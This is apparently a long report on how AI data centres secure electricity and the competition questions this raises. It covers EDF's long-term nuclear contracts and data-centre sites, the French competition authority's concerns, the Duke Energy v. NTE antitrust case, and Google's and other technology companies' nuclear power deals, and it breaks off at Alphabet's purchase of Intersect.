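Industrial companies have signed for more. EDF agreed to supply the steelmaker ArcelorMittal for 18 years (EDF, 2026), and TotalEnergies signed for 12 years from 2028 to cover about 60% of the needs of its French refineries and chemical plants. An aluminium smelter at Dunkirk agreed in principle to a ten-year deal with a significant upfront payment. A company can get one of these contracts before it has a working plant. In a deal EDF announced in July (EDF, 2026), H4 Marseille Fos, which plans to make synthetic fuel, signed for about 150 MW over ten years from 2032, when its plant is due to open.

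By mid-2026 EDF had signed long-term contracts with energy-intensive companies for up to 21 TWh a year, or about 6% of its expected nuclear output. Data4's contract is equivalent to about 1% of the 21 TWh.

The 2010 commitments have expired but are still a useful yardstick. If EDF's sales to large customers fell below their 2009 level, a fallback rule limited the volume it could hold back from the market to a figure between 20 and 30 TWh a year, adjusted for market growth. If the 21 TWh were all in ten-year contracts, a tenth would count as returned each year and about 19 TWh would stay tied up. That is just under the bottom of the old range, but EDF's shorter contracts with other customers would add to it. The old five-year cap on contract length would have ruled out every allocation contract described here. As under the commitments, companies can resell surplus power, including to competitors.

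### EDF as a landlord

EDF also owns many old power station sites with land and a good position for connecting to the grid, which may be harder to get in France than electricity. By the end of July 2026 it had invited proposals for data centres on six sites, with a total capacity of more than 2 GW.

EDF chose SoftBank as preferred bidder to build a 400 MW data centre on the site of a former power station at Bouchain, in northern France. It also entered exclusive talks about a site at Montereau, south-east of Paris, with OpCore, a joint venture between the French telecoms group iliad and funds managed by the investment company InfraVia. OpCore plans to spend about €4 billion on a data centre of several hundred megawatts. In November 2026, EDF was setting up a new unit to make money from its unused land, beginning with data centres on former fossil-fuel sites, according to La Lettre's *France's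 EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026).

The Bouchain agreement covers a lease but not a supply of nuclear power, so SoftBank would still need to arrange its electricity. EDF said it judged the bids on their technical, legal and financial strength, their environmental impact, and how well they suited the site and the local area. It did not mention their effect on competition between AI companies. Neither SoftBank nor OpCore is a hyperscaler, but judging bids on financial strength favours wealthy bidders.

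### The competition authority's concerns

The fullest official account of energy and competition in AI is the Autorité de la concurrence's *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), published on 17 December. Some of its concerns rest on evidence about the French grid, while others are warnings about what companies could do.

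| Concern | What the authority offers in support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Long waits for a grid connection | An average of five to seven years; pressure on the grid around Paris and Marseille | Documented, although it gives no source for the average |
| Capacity that companies reserve and do not use | A large gap between reserved and used capacity; fears expressed by several companies | Gap documented, without figures; deliberate blocking only a possibility |
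| Better supply terms for the largest companies | The financial strength of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have about 58% of the world's hyperscale capacity | Possibility |
| Discrimination or refusal to supply by EDF | No example | Warning |

Marseille is a clear example of a shortage of grid capacity. Data centres there began to compete for it with other local projects, including one to supply electricity to ships in port. The grid operator, RTE, worked with local officials and data centre companies to build a new substation north of the city, which will serve more than 300 MW of projects.

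The authority has less evidence that anyone is hoarding capacity. It lists abandoned projects, delays and the gradual growth of demand at new sites as reasons for the gap between reserved and used capacity, and adds that some companies might be trying to block others. France has already tightened its rules. Since 2023, anyone reserving capacity has had to show control of the land. Grid operators can reduce a customer's reserved capacity if the customer never draws that much, or take some back if a site does not grow as planned. Officials were also discussing whether to give capacity to the projects that are ready first rather than those that applied first.

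A fast-track grid connection procedure created in 2025 could favour large projects. It offers a connection in three to four years, but only to customers needing between 400 MW and 1 GW. RTE set aside 3.1 GW at four sites for it at the government's request. A smaller AI company that needed 50 MW would have to rent space in a larger project or join the ordinary queue and wait two or three years longer.

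The authority says only that it cannot rule out harm to competition from supply contracts. Its examples of technology companies buying nuclear power are mostly American. It warned EDF not to use allocation contracts to discriminate between customers, refuse to supply them or lock up the market for large industrial users. The authority and the French energy regulator had raised the same point with the government in January 2024. The warning could also apply to a policy of favouring local firms. The French developer Mistral wants France to reserve its nuclear power for European companies, according to *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026).

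The authority calls the risks of grid saturation and tight electricity supply hypothetical in France for now. Later figures support that view on electricity supply. France exported a record 51 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to EDF, while RTE expects all French data centres to use 19 to 28 TWh in all of 2035. A hyperscaler would have to buy an enormous amount of power to leave other buyers short. A smaller amount could be enough if demand from other users grew quickly, and EDF's next reactor in France is not due until 2038.

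### Could smaller models help smaller companies?

The authority also argues that some companies could avoid the problem by using less energy. It calls this frugality, which means choosing the smallest system that will do the job and limiting its environmental impact. A small model costs less to run and may work on computers a customer already owns, so a company without a large data centre could compete on price.

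The authority's best evidence comes from Mistral's work with the consultancy Carbone 4, which found that Mistral's smallest model had an environmental impact about 100 times lower than its largest. The small model still handled simple requests well. The authority also cites studies in which small models performed well on medical images and other narrow tasks.

This supports a claim about specialised products better than one about frontier models. The authority accepts that the largest models are better at generating text. Large companies can also save energy. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini apps fell by a factor of 33 in a year, and both Google and Microsoft offer small models. Frugality may therefore help a small company sell a useful service, but it does not give the company an obvious way to train a model that competes with the best.

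### Enforcement since the study

In *Energy and Data Centers* (April 2026), Binchet, Cousin and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Addleshaw Goddard, review competition cases involving data centres. The cases concern issues such as suspected agreements between data centre builders not to hire each other's staff and the difficulty of switching between cloud providers, and none concerns a power contract. The lawyers nevertheless expect more scrutiny, and think that authorities are ready to act early in AI markets even without formally finding that a company is dominant.

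A traditional competition case would be easier to bring against EDF than against one of its customers, because European rules on abuse of a dominant position apply only to dominant companies. EDF is an obvious candidate as the seller of France's nuclear power. No AI company is close to being dominant as a buyer, since all French data centres together used only about 10 TWh a year at the start of the decade. The authority could still examine a particular contract as an agreement that restricts competition, but it would have to show that the contract left other buyers with too few alternatives.

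## Duke Energy and NTE: a power contract tested under United States antitrust law

The American case closest to the question about AI came from the Carolinas, where NTE, a small power company, accused Duke Energy of using a long-term contract to keep it out of the market. Duke owned power plants and transmission lines, and held about 90% of the region's wholesale market, in which towns and cities buy electricity for their residents. NTE built gas-fired plants and needed Duke's lines to reach customers. The companies settled in March 2026, just before a trial, so no jury decided whether Duke had broken the law. The fullest account is the appeal court's ruling by Niemeyer (2024), in *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC v. NTE Carolinas II, LLC*. At that stage, the court had to read disputed evidence in NTE's favour because NTE was the side seeking a trial.

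### One large customer was free to leave

NTE began building its first plant in the region, at Kings Mountain, North Carolina, in 2014 and won nine customers from Duke with lower prices. According to Duke's own reports, Duke charged about $60–65 per MWh for energy, against NTE's $40–45, and its monthly capacity charge was more than twice NTE's. But most of Duke's customers had signed 20-year contracts and had to give several years' notice to leave, including one that had to give ten years' notice.

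The exception was the city of Fayetteville, whose demand peaked at about 500 MW. Its contract ran to 2032, but the city could leave from July 2024. NTE planned a second, 475 MW plant at Reidsville and needed a large customer to justify building it. No other major customer would be free soon enough, so failing to win Fayetteville could end the project.

### How the discount worked

In 2019 Duke offered Fayetteville a package worth $325 million. Duke would cut the city's price by $30 per kilowatt a year from January 2021 to June 2024, a period when the city was already obliged to buy from Duke. This cut was worth about $42 million. In return, Fayetteville would stay with Duke after 2024 and pay more than NTE would have charged. Duke would also pay almost four times as much as before for spare power from Butler Warner, an inefficient city-owned plant. A Duke employee acknowledged that this was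 above the market price.

Duke called its combination of an early discount and a long renewal "blend-and-extend". NTE's expert illustrated it with these prices, in dollars per kilowatt per month:

| Years | Old Duke contract | Switching to NTE in 2024 | New Duke contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 9.64 | 9.64 | 7.14 |
| 2024–2032 | 9.64 | 6.65 | 7.37 |
| **Average** | **9.64** | **7.40** | **7.31** |

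NTE's price was about 10% lower than Duke's in every year for which it could compete, but Duke's offer was cheaper over the whole period because it discounted the first three years, when NTE had nothing to sell Fayetteville. To match Duke's average price, NTE would have had to charge about $6.54 from 2024, a cut of less than 2%, so on these figures the early discount alone made Duke's offer only slightly cheaper. The Butler Warner payments, which the example leaves out, widened the gap.

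Niemeyer compared the offer to a package discount, in which a seller cuts the price of something only it can supply if the customer also buys something that rivals sell for less. He also saw that Duke could repeat the tactic, because the more it charged under one contract, the larger the discount it could offer at the next renewal.

Duke argued that it had kept a customer by lowering its price, which is what competition is supposed to achieve. It said it would make $60 million on the renewal, while NTE's expert calculated that the price was below cost. Fayetteville also had ordinary reasons to prefer Duke, since its consultants warned that NTE was a greater credit risk and that its costs could be more volatile. But Duke's internal papers included a plan to recover about $40 million of fixed costs from its other customers, who would have paid for part of Fayetteville's discount.

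### The cancelled grid connection

NTE had agreed to pay Duke about $59 million to connect the Reidsville plant to the grid. In February 2019 Duke told NTE to stop paying on the agreed schedule and wait for invoices. Duke then sent no invoices for the payments due in March and May. When NTE suspended work on the connection, as its contract allowed, Duke declared a breach and demanded the money. Duke said it had sent invoices but later admitted that this was false.

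In damaging emails, one Duke official hoped to settle the Fayetteville deal and "ruin NTE's plans", and another greeted the suspension with "breach! breach! punt em!" In September Duke ended the agreement and listed the Reidsville project as cancelled in the public queue for grid connections, which lenders and customers consult. Fayetteville signed with Duke in November. FERC, the federal electricity regulator, ruled in May 2020 that Duke had needed its approval to end the agreement, but by then NTE had lost Fayetteville as a customer.

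### Judging the conduct as a whole

NTE sued under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids a company to monopolise a market. In 2022 the trial judge divided NTE's complaint into five parts, including predatory pricing and refusal to deal, and found each lawful under the test for that kind of conduct. He then reasoned that "0 + 0 = 0", meaning that lawful acts could not add up to an unlawful one.

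The appeal court disagreed and sent the case back for trial before a different judge. Niemeyer accepted the first judge's method of assessing each act separately where each fits a well-defined category, but thought it too rigid for a campaign whose parts depended on one another. Cancelling the connection made NTE look unreliable while Fayetteville was choosing a supplier, and the discount made it harder for NTE to win even if the city trusted it. He relied partly on a 1905 Supreme Court decision in which Justice Holmes wrote that "the plan may make the parts unlawful."

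Regulation did not protect Duke either. FERC had approved the Fayetteville contract without seeing the whole deal, because Duke had not sent it the Butler Warner agreement. Niemeyer also cited *Otter Tail* (1973), in which the Supreme Court held a power company liable for refusing to sell or transmit electricity to towns that wanted to run their own systems, even though a federal regulator had some power to intervene.

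In *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions*, Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey (2026), lawyers at Clifford Chance, argue that the ruling conflicts with *linkLine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court refused to combine two failed claims into a successful one. They fear that companies will avoid hard but lawful competition if a jury can add lawful acts together. Their concern has some force, because a plaintiff can describe almost any series of business decisions as a campaign. It is weaker on these facts, because the law does not need to encourage false claims about invoices.

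Duke asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The federal government advised against it, and Duke Energy's *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* (2025) criticized the government for calling the ruling routine while using a similar approach in its own suits against the largest technology companies. The Court declined to hear the case on 12 January 2026. Duke settled on secret terms on 6 March, when it reportedly faced more than half a billion dollars in damages, which courts triple in successful private antitrust suits.

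The appeal court's ruling still stands. It binds federal trial courts in only five states, but one of them is Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

### If the excluder is a buyer

Duke was a seller that shut out another seller, but an AI company could use blend-and-extend in reverse to shut out other buyers. It would offer to pay more now in return for a longer contract. Suppose a generator has three years left on a contract to supply a large AI company with a constant 300 MW at $60 per MWh. A newcomer offers $85 per MWh for the following nine years. The large company offers $80 for all 12 years, starting immediately.

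The generator accepts the $80 because waiting for the newcomer would give it an average of $78.75, even though the newcomer would have paid more for the only years it could bid on. Ignoring interest, the newcomer could still win by raising its bid to just under $87 or by paying the generator about $39 million in advance. A 300 MW data centre costs $15 billion at Stargate's announced price, so a well-funded developer could easily afford this. The tactic would work better if the newcomer could not raise the money, or if the large company also interfered with its rival's grid connection, as NTE said Duke had done.

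### What a plaintiff would have to prove

A developer that sued over such a deal would first need to define two markets, one in which the companies buy power and another in which customers are harmed, such as the market for AI models. Section 2 requires monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it. According to the law firm Ellis & Winters, the trial judge left that question open despite Duke's 90% share, because there was also evidence of limits on Duke's ability to control prices. No AI company comes near 90% of either market, since data centres use only a small part of American electricity and several companies develop frontier models.

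Section 1 of the Sherman Act is more promising, because it covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and does not require a monopoly. The plaintiff would still have to show that the agreement tied up a large share of the market. In *Tampa Electric* (1961) the Supreme Court upheld a power company's contract to buy all the coal for a plant from one supplier for 20 years, because the contract covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market. In the government's case against Microsoft, the appeal court said in 2001 that a section 1 violation usually requires the agreement to tie up roughly 40% or 50% of the market.

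The result would therefore depend heavily on how a court drew the market's boundaries. A 1 GW contract takes 1% of a region with 100 GW of generation, but a third of a market limited to 3 GW of firm power that can reach a data centre within two years. The plaintiff would argue that the narrow market is the right one because delay is very expensive. The defendant would reply that developers can build in another state, and that power from a new plant should not count because nobody else could have bought it.

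*Tampa Electric* makes it hard to challenge a contract for its length alone. Length matters more when most of the market is under contract. If buyers hold 20-year contracts whose end dates are evenly spread, only 5% of the power becomes available each year, compared with 20% under five-year contracts. NTE had difficulty because only one large customer was about to become available. An AI developer could make a similar argument if the few plants near its site had sold all their output into the 2040s.

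Losing a contract is not enough for an antitrust claim, since the law protects competition rather than individual competitors. NTE could point to evidence that its operating costs were lower than Duke's and that other customers would pay for Duke's discount. An AI plaintiff would need to show something similar, such as higher model prices, slower improvement or fewer companies able to rent out computing power. That would be difficult while several well-funded developers compete at the frontier. A higher electricity bill would be weak evidence because electricity is a small part of a developer's costs, but a three-year delay in opening would carry more weight.

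The defendant would then give business reasons for the deal, since it needs the electricity and its promise to buy may have financed the plant. Duke likewise said it cancelled NTE's connection because NTE had not paid. Niemeyer accepted that this would be a good defence if true, but left the question to a jury because invoices were missing. A covenant forbidding a generator to serve other AI developers would be harder to justify, as Alcoa's power covenants were, because the buyer gets the same electricity without it. The plaintiff could also look for power that the company bought and left unused, or for emails like Duke's.

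### Paying too much on purpose

A company might instead bid so much for power that smaller rivals cannot afford it. The Supreme Court set the test for this in *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co.* (2007). Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, bought about 65% of the alder logs for sale in the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a smaller sawmill, closed in 2001 and alleged that Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to drive it out of business. Logs made up as much as 75% of a sawmill's costs. A jury awarded Ross-Simmons $26 million, which the trial court tripled to about $79 million.

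The Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside. It held that a plaintiff must prove two things:

- The high bids pushed the buyer's costs so far up that it sold its own product at a loss.
- The buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering those losses later, by using its power as a dominant buyer to force input prices down.

The Court had applied much the same test to predatory pricing since 1993. It reasoned that companies bid up the price of inputs for many innocent reasons, such as a mistaken forecast or a plan to expand, and that courts could discourage useful competition by punishing such bidding.

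The loss requirement would be especially hard to meet for electricity. Doubling the price of power would raise a data centre's total cost by less than 5%, so a developer with a 10% profit margin could pay double and still sell above cost. Some developers may already be selling below cost, but their losses would come mainly from chips, and the plaintiff would have to show that overpaying for power caused the losses.

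Recovering the losses looks even less likely. A developer that overpays under a 20-year fixed-price contract keeps overpaying until the contract ends. It could get cheaper power on later contracts only if generators had few other customers, but they can sell to utilities, factories and households.

The Court noted, however, that a buyer whose rivals for the input also compete with it in selling the product might be able to recover its losses by driving them out and charging its own customers more. This fits AI better than sawmills, because the developers that compete for power also compete for users. But a developer would still need to eliminate enough rivals to control the price of AI models. A plaintiff would probably do better to attack a contract's exclusivity or its package of terms, relying on Niemeyer's refusal to judge Duke's offer by simply comparing price and cost.

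### The argument over enforcement

Jonathan Kanter led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that energy would be "an extremely important area of focus for antitrust enforcers", because data centres raise the cost of power for local communities and businesses.

Paul Steidler replied in *Kanter's Wrong*, written for the Lexington Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He argued that federal and state regulators already oversee electricity closely, that technology companies can choose among many states or build their own plants, and that long-term contracts help power companies invest. He also thought that antitrust enforcement would undercut the Trump administration's efforts to increase electricity supply.

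The Duke case weakens Steidler's point about regulators, since FERC acted only after Fayetteville had signed. His point about location is stronger and would help a defendant argue for a wide market. Kanter is mostly concerned about higher household bills, which are a different harm from the exclusion of smaller AI companies. If data centres raise those bills just by using a lot of electricity, that may call for new rules on who pays for the grid, but it is not an antitrust violation.

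Gail Slater, who then led the division, took a position between them in *Competition Powers Growth and Affordable Electricity*, published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026. She wrote that power deals by large technology companies are not inherently a problem and can pay for new generation. The division would ask whether a transaction risked foreclosing competition, raising rivals' costs or undermining access to the market, the same harms that Krattenmaker and Salop described. But she was writing mainly about mergers, which the government can review and block in advance. Ordinary power purchase agreements do not normally get such a review. Her example was the division's settlement over the merger of two generators, Constellation and Calpine, which concerned competition among sellers of electricity.

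Slater resigned ten days after the article appeared. The law firm Proskauer (2026) noted wide reports that the White House had forced her out. Omeed Assefi ran the division until June, when media reported that a memo had given its powers to Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, according to Sidley's *Antitrust and Competition Update* (2026). In July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, as an Assistant Attorney General (FCC's *Chairman Carr Congratulates Adam Candeub on Nomination* (2026)). In September Woodward was still speaking for the department on antitrust, and there was no sign that the Senate had confirmed Candeub.

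At his Senate hearing in August, Candeub favoured interpreting consumer welfare to include more than prices, according to FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*. That interpretation could help a case based on delay or lost choice, which are more likely harms from a shortage of power than higher prices.

Neither the division nor the Federal Trade Commission appears to have challenged an AI company's power purchases since Slater's article. The division has continued its cases against technology companies in other markets. In September 2026 a court ordered Google to make its advertising systems work with rivals' products, and the Department of Justice (2026) stressed that the remedy went beyond banning the original conduct. A similar order about electricity might require a company to resell unused power, but the government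 would have to win a case first.

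## Google's nuclear contracts with Constellation

On 6 October 2026 Google agreed to buy 3,590 MW of power from Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, for use in PJM. PJM is the country's largest grid and covers the District of Columbia and 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey. The total is nearly three times what Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw. About a quarter of it, 890 MW, will come from new capacity, and the other 2,700 MW will come from plants that already run. The effects of the two parts on other buyers therefore need to be assessed separately.

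### What Google agreed to buy

The 890 MW will come from uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Google will buy the extra output under a 20-year power purchase agreement, and Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the work. An uprate can involve new turbines, steam generators and digital controls. Constellation plans to finish the first one by 2028, and Google expects all of them to be complete before the end of 2032.

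A separate 15-year agreement covers the 2,700 MW. BNN Bloomberg's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026) reported that Google did not tie this power to any particular plant. Constellation also owns many gas-fired plants, so some of the electricity may not be nuclear. The two companies also plan to look for sites and evaluate projects for new generation and storage, starting in PJM, but they have not committed to building any.

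In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026), who runs Google's energy purchasing, says Google has made possible more than 1.5 GW of new nuclear capacity in the United States. The total includes the 890 MW, a reactor restart in Iowa of over 600 MW and some smaller uprates in Georgia. It rightly leaves out the 2,700 MW.

### Would the uprates have happened anyway?

Google describes itself as the "anchor customer" whose long commitment allows Constellation to invest. This is plausible given the cost of the uprates, which is $4.3 billion for 890 MW, or about $4.8 million per megawatt. If Constellation repays that over 20 years and the reactors run 93% of the time, as its fleet did in the second quarter of 2026, the repayments come to about $52 per MWh at 6% interest and $65 at 9%, before fuel and any tax credits. Without a contract, Constellation would depend on wholesale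 prices staying at about that level for two decades.

But Constellation was planning uprates before it signed with Google. A factsheet from Constellation (2025) described an $800 million project to add 158 MW at the Braidwood and Byron plants in Illinois, and said similar projects at other plants could bring the total to one gigawatt over the next decade. The Illinois project would cost about $5.1 million per megawatt, slightly more than the uprates for Google. So some of the 890 MW would probably have been added anyway, perhaps later. But the factsheet did not commit Constellation to the other projects, and Google's money probably made most of the work certain.

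Uprates are also limited in number. Constellation's agreements with Google, Amazon, Meta and Walmart involve uprates of 890, 190, 30 and 30 MW respectively, a total of 1,140 MW. This is more than the gigawatt Constellation described in 2025. A newcomer seeking an uprate would probably have to approach another plant owner or pay for a different kind of plant. But Google is not taking any power that the newcomer could otherwise have bought.

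### Can other buyers still get the existing power?

Anyone with a grid connection can still physically get power from PJM's common wholesale market, either directly or through a supplier. Constellation's plants will continue to supply that market. Constellation says that the agreement will help keep them running "without taking resources off the grid", which is accurate but incomplete.

Suppose a newcomer wants 300 MW for a data centre in PJM. If Google would have built the same data centres without the contract, total supply and demand are unchanged and the newcomer pays the same market price, but it can no longer buy that particular output at a fixed price for 15 years. The contract would do more harm if it led Google to build more data centres than it otherwise would have, because demand would rise without new supply.

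PJM has little spare capacity. It forecasts that data centres and other large loads will add 30 to 34 GW of demand by the early 2030s (St. John, 2026, *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*). The cost of securing enough capacity for the hours of highest demand has risen more than eightfold in a few years. In October Google and the company Voltus set a target of freeing 1 GW in PJM by paying homes and businesses to use less power at those times. Even if they reach it, the uprates and these savings would total 1,890 MW, less than the 2,700 MW Google is buying from existing plants.

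Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, defends contracts for existing output as the quickest way to get data centres running. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country would never build a data economy if every data centre had to wait for a new power plant. He has existing output to sell, and his approach leaves someone else to build the capacity that replaces it. But his point about speed is fair, given how much a year's delay costs an AI developer.

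### How much of the supply Google has taken

The best measure would be Google's share of the nuclear output in PJM that owners have not yet sold, but Constellation's output gives a rough guide. Its reactors produced 44,160 GWh in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20.2 GW on average. A constant 2,700 MW for Google would be 13% of that. Google's share of Constellation's PJM nuclear output is higher, because the total includes reactors in New York and Texas. The share would be lower if gas plants supplied part of the contract.

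Constellation has also made long-term commitments to sell another 890 MW of existing output, signed that same quarter (Google's uprates are coincidentally the same size), and about 1,100 MW from the Clinton plant in Illinois to Meta. Together with Google's 2,700 MW, these total roughly 4,700 MW, or 23% of the company's average nuclear output. Not all of the rest is available, since Constellation also supplies about 2.5 million retail customer accounts.

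These shares are well below the 40% or 50% that American courts usually look for, and they would be smaller still if the market included other owners and other kinds of plant instead of one company's reactors. No report of the deal mentions an exclusionary covenant. Constellation has sold power to Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which compete with one another, and it signed with Amazon six days before it signed with Google.

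Smaller buyers can still get contracts. Walmart signed for 176 MW from the Dresden plant in June 2026, which Dominguez called the first nuclear PPA with a large retailer. In November, a month after the Google deal, Constellation was still offering its existing output, now paired with batteries, new generation or payments to customers who cut their use (Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). But the contracts it signed in the second quarter start between 2029 and 2032, so a newcomer would have to pay market prices until then.

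If Google's purchase made long contracts more expensive, the harm would be modest. An extra $10 per MWh would cost a 1 GW data centre at most $88 million a year, or about 1% of its total cost. Creditworthiness could be a bigger obstacle. At an illustrative $60 per MWh, Google would owe about $1.4 billion a year for the 2,700 MW, or $21 billion over 15 years. A newcomer buying 300 MW on the same terms would owe $158 million a year, and Constellation might require a guarantee from a wealthier company.

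### Does the contract keep plants open?

The 2,700 MW would also count as additional capacity if it came from plants that would otherwise have closed. Constellation and Google make roughly this claim, saying that steady revenue will keep existing plants viable.

Constellation's predecessor closed Three Mile Island's Unit 1 in Pennsylvania in 2019 for economic reasons, although the reactor was running well. The Clinton plant in Illinois had also struggled financially, and the state kept it open with zero-emission credits, which pay for power produced without carbon emissions.

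Monitoring Analytics (2025), the company that monitors PJM's markets for signs of market power, judges the incentive to keep a plant running by comparing its net revenue with its costs. A reactor in PJM earns its income mainly from selling electricity and from a capacity payment for being available when demand is highest. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) cites a rise in the capacity price from $30 to $270 per megawatt per day between 2023 and 2024. For a reactor that runs 93% of the time, $270 a day is about $12 per MWh.

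Suppose the reactor sells its electricity for $50 per MWh and costs $35 per MWh to run, a round figure for existing American reactors. The capacity payment adds $12, leaving a margin of $27. The reactor would lose money only if the price of electricity fell below $23, so it would not need a contract with Google to stay open.

Federal law gives it further protection until the end of 2032. A tax credit for existing reactors, known as 45U, is worth up to $15 per MWh to owners that meet its wage rules. It shrinks by 80 cents for every dollar by which income from sales exceeds $25 per MWh. Before adjustment for inflation, it works like this:

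| Income from sales ($ per MWh) | Tax credit ($ per MWh) | Total ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 30 | 11 | 41 |
| 40 | 3 | 43 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

The credit therefore keeps a reactor's income at $40 or more unless the market price drops below $25. A 15-year contract starting in 2027 would add little security in its first six years, and most of its value to Constellation would come in the last nine.

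The defence is more convincing for those later years. *Carbon Abatement Value of Existing Clean Generators* (2025), by the economic consultancy Brattle, finds that typical PJM reactors are likely to face severe financial trouble in the mid-2030s if government support ends. Owners also have to decide years in advance whether to renew a reactor's licence and replace its ageing parts. A contract that runs into the 2040s can settle that decision before anyone knows what prices will be.

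Whether those difficulties arrive depends largely on demand from data centres. If PJM's forecast is right, electricity will be scarce and expensive in the mid-2030s, and the reactors should be able to cover their costs without Google. The contract would then have given Google a good price on power that others wanted. If the forecast is much too high, prices could fall far enough to threaten reactors, and Google's payments might save some of them, but a newcomer would have little trouble finding power anyway. The contract is therefore least likely to add supply when Google's rivals most need it.

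### The other nuclear deals

Other large technology companies have made similar agreements, and the mix of new and existing power varies a good deal.

| Buyer and plant | Megawatts | New or existing plant | Length | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Crane (Pennsylvania) | 835 | Restart of a closed reactor | 20 years | Second half of 2027 |
| Google, Duane Arnold (Iowa) | Over 600 | Restart of a closed reactor | 25 years | 2029 |
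| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs (Maryland) | 190 | Uprate of an existing plant | 20 years | – |
| Meta, Clinton (Illinois) | 1,100 | Existing, with a 30 MW uprate | 20 years | June 2027 |
| Meta, three Vistra plants (Ohio and Pennsylvania) | 2,609 | Existing, with 433 MW of uprates | 20 years | Late 2026 |
| Oracle, Point Beach (Wisconsin) | Part of the output | Existing | – | Needs state approval |
| Amazon, Cascade (Washington State) | 320, perhaps 960 | New reactors, **no construction permit** | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

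Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, had been closed for exactly five years when Constellation announced the contract with Microsoft in 2024, so of the deals, this one most clearly adds capacity. Restarts are even scarcer than uprates because only a handful of closed American reactors are in good enough condition, and Microsoft and Google have contracted for two of them.

Clinton is the best evidence that a contract can keep a plant open. World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal* reports that Meta's purchases begin in June 2027, when the Illinois support runs out, and will help the plant renew its licence for another 20 years. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, reports that Amazon's contract supports an expansion at Calvert Cliffs, and Constellation says the contract will also extend the plant's life.

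Oracle's agreement at Point Beach adds no capacity. The plant has run since 1970 and already serves Wisconsin households. Oracle would cover about $300 million of its rising costs, which would protect the plant's other customers from higher bills. Amazon also buys existing output from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, where it originally planned to co-locate data centers.

Amazon's right to buy power from Cascade is at the opposite extreme, because all of the plant's power would be additional if it is built. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) describes a plan for up to 12 small reactors designed by X-energy, a company in which Amazon owns shares. Amazon is funding early development of the first four, but nobody has applied for a construction permit, and X-energy has warned investors that the project depends on Amazon's money. Meta has backed planned reactors by Oklo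 and TerraPower, which also had no construction permits when Meta signed in January 2026.

Cascade could still make it harder for a rival that wanted the same reactor design to get fuel. X-energy's first fuel plant will be able to supply 11 reactors, one fewer than the full Cascade project would need. X-energy has not said which plant will fuel Cascade, so this bottleneck is only a possibility.

### Who is buying, and how much is new

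Constellation's deals are concentrated among a few buyers. Its contracts with the four hyperscalers, plus the 920 MW it sold in the second quarter of 2026, total about 6,600 MW. The hyperscalers account for at least 86% of this, and Google alone for 54%. The hyperscalers' share could be higher because Constellation did not name most of that quarter's buyers.

Uprates and the Crane restart make up about 1,975 MW, or 30% of the total. If the Clinton plant would have closed without its deal with Meta, the share that adds supply rises to 46%. The difference depends entirely on a judgement about one plant, so the megawatts in a press release are a poor guide to whether a deal adds supply.

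### Contracts, certificates and new supply

Golden and colleagues examine how different ways of buying clean power affect what gets built. In their model, a data centre operator can buy renewable energy certificates, sign a power purchase agreement, or generate power at its own site. Developers then decide whether to build new wind or solar plants, and they pay more to borrow if their income is uncertain.

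A certificate is a right to claim that a megawatt-hour came from a renewable source, and its owner can sell it separately from the electricity. In the model, buying only certificates leads to almost no new plants. On-site generation with storage leads to the most because it removes the developer's uncertainty about revenue. A power purchase agreement can also reduce that uncertainty, but it adds less new supply in the model.

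The model also explains why a company can buy enough renewable power to match its whole annual consumption and still strain the grid. A data centre runs at night, when its solar farm produces nothing, so other plants have to supply it. Golden and colleagues call this mismatch a "timing wedge". Nuclear power largely avoids it, since reactors run day and night. But an existing reactor was already running at night before Google signed, so buying its output does not reduce the shortfall for other customers.

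The model covers wind and solar, but its reasoning also applies to Google's purchases. The 20-year PPA for 890 MW affects a decision to invest in new equipment. The 2,700 MW agreement affects supply more like a certificate does, unless it keeps a plant from closing.

Golden and colleagues also tested the model against the release dates of large AI models, comparing areas near data centres with similar areas elsewhere. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected PJM zone. The size of the effect is uncertain because release dates only roughly indicate when a data centre is busiest, and the researchers could verify training details for only four AI models. Its direction is more believable, and the effect applies to any AI company that adds demand without adding supply, with or without a nuclear contract.

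## Companies that own their power plants: Alphabet, Intersect and xAI

A company can get more control over its power supply by owning the plant than by signing a contract. Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought Intersect, a developer of solar farms, batteries and data centre sites. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, put gas turbines near its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee.

### What Alphabet bought

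Alphabet (2025) announced in December that it would pay $4.75 billion in cash for Intersect and take on its debt. Google already owned a minority stake. The deal closed in March 2026, according to the Milken Institute's *The Deal Behind-the-Meter*.

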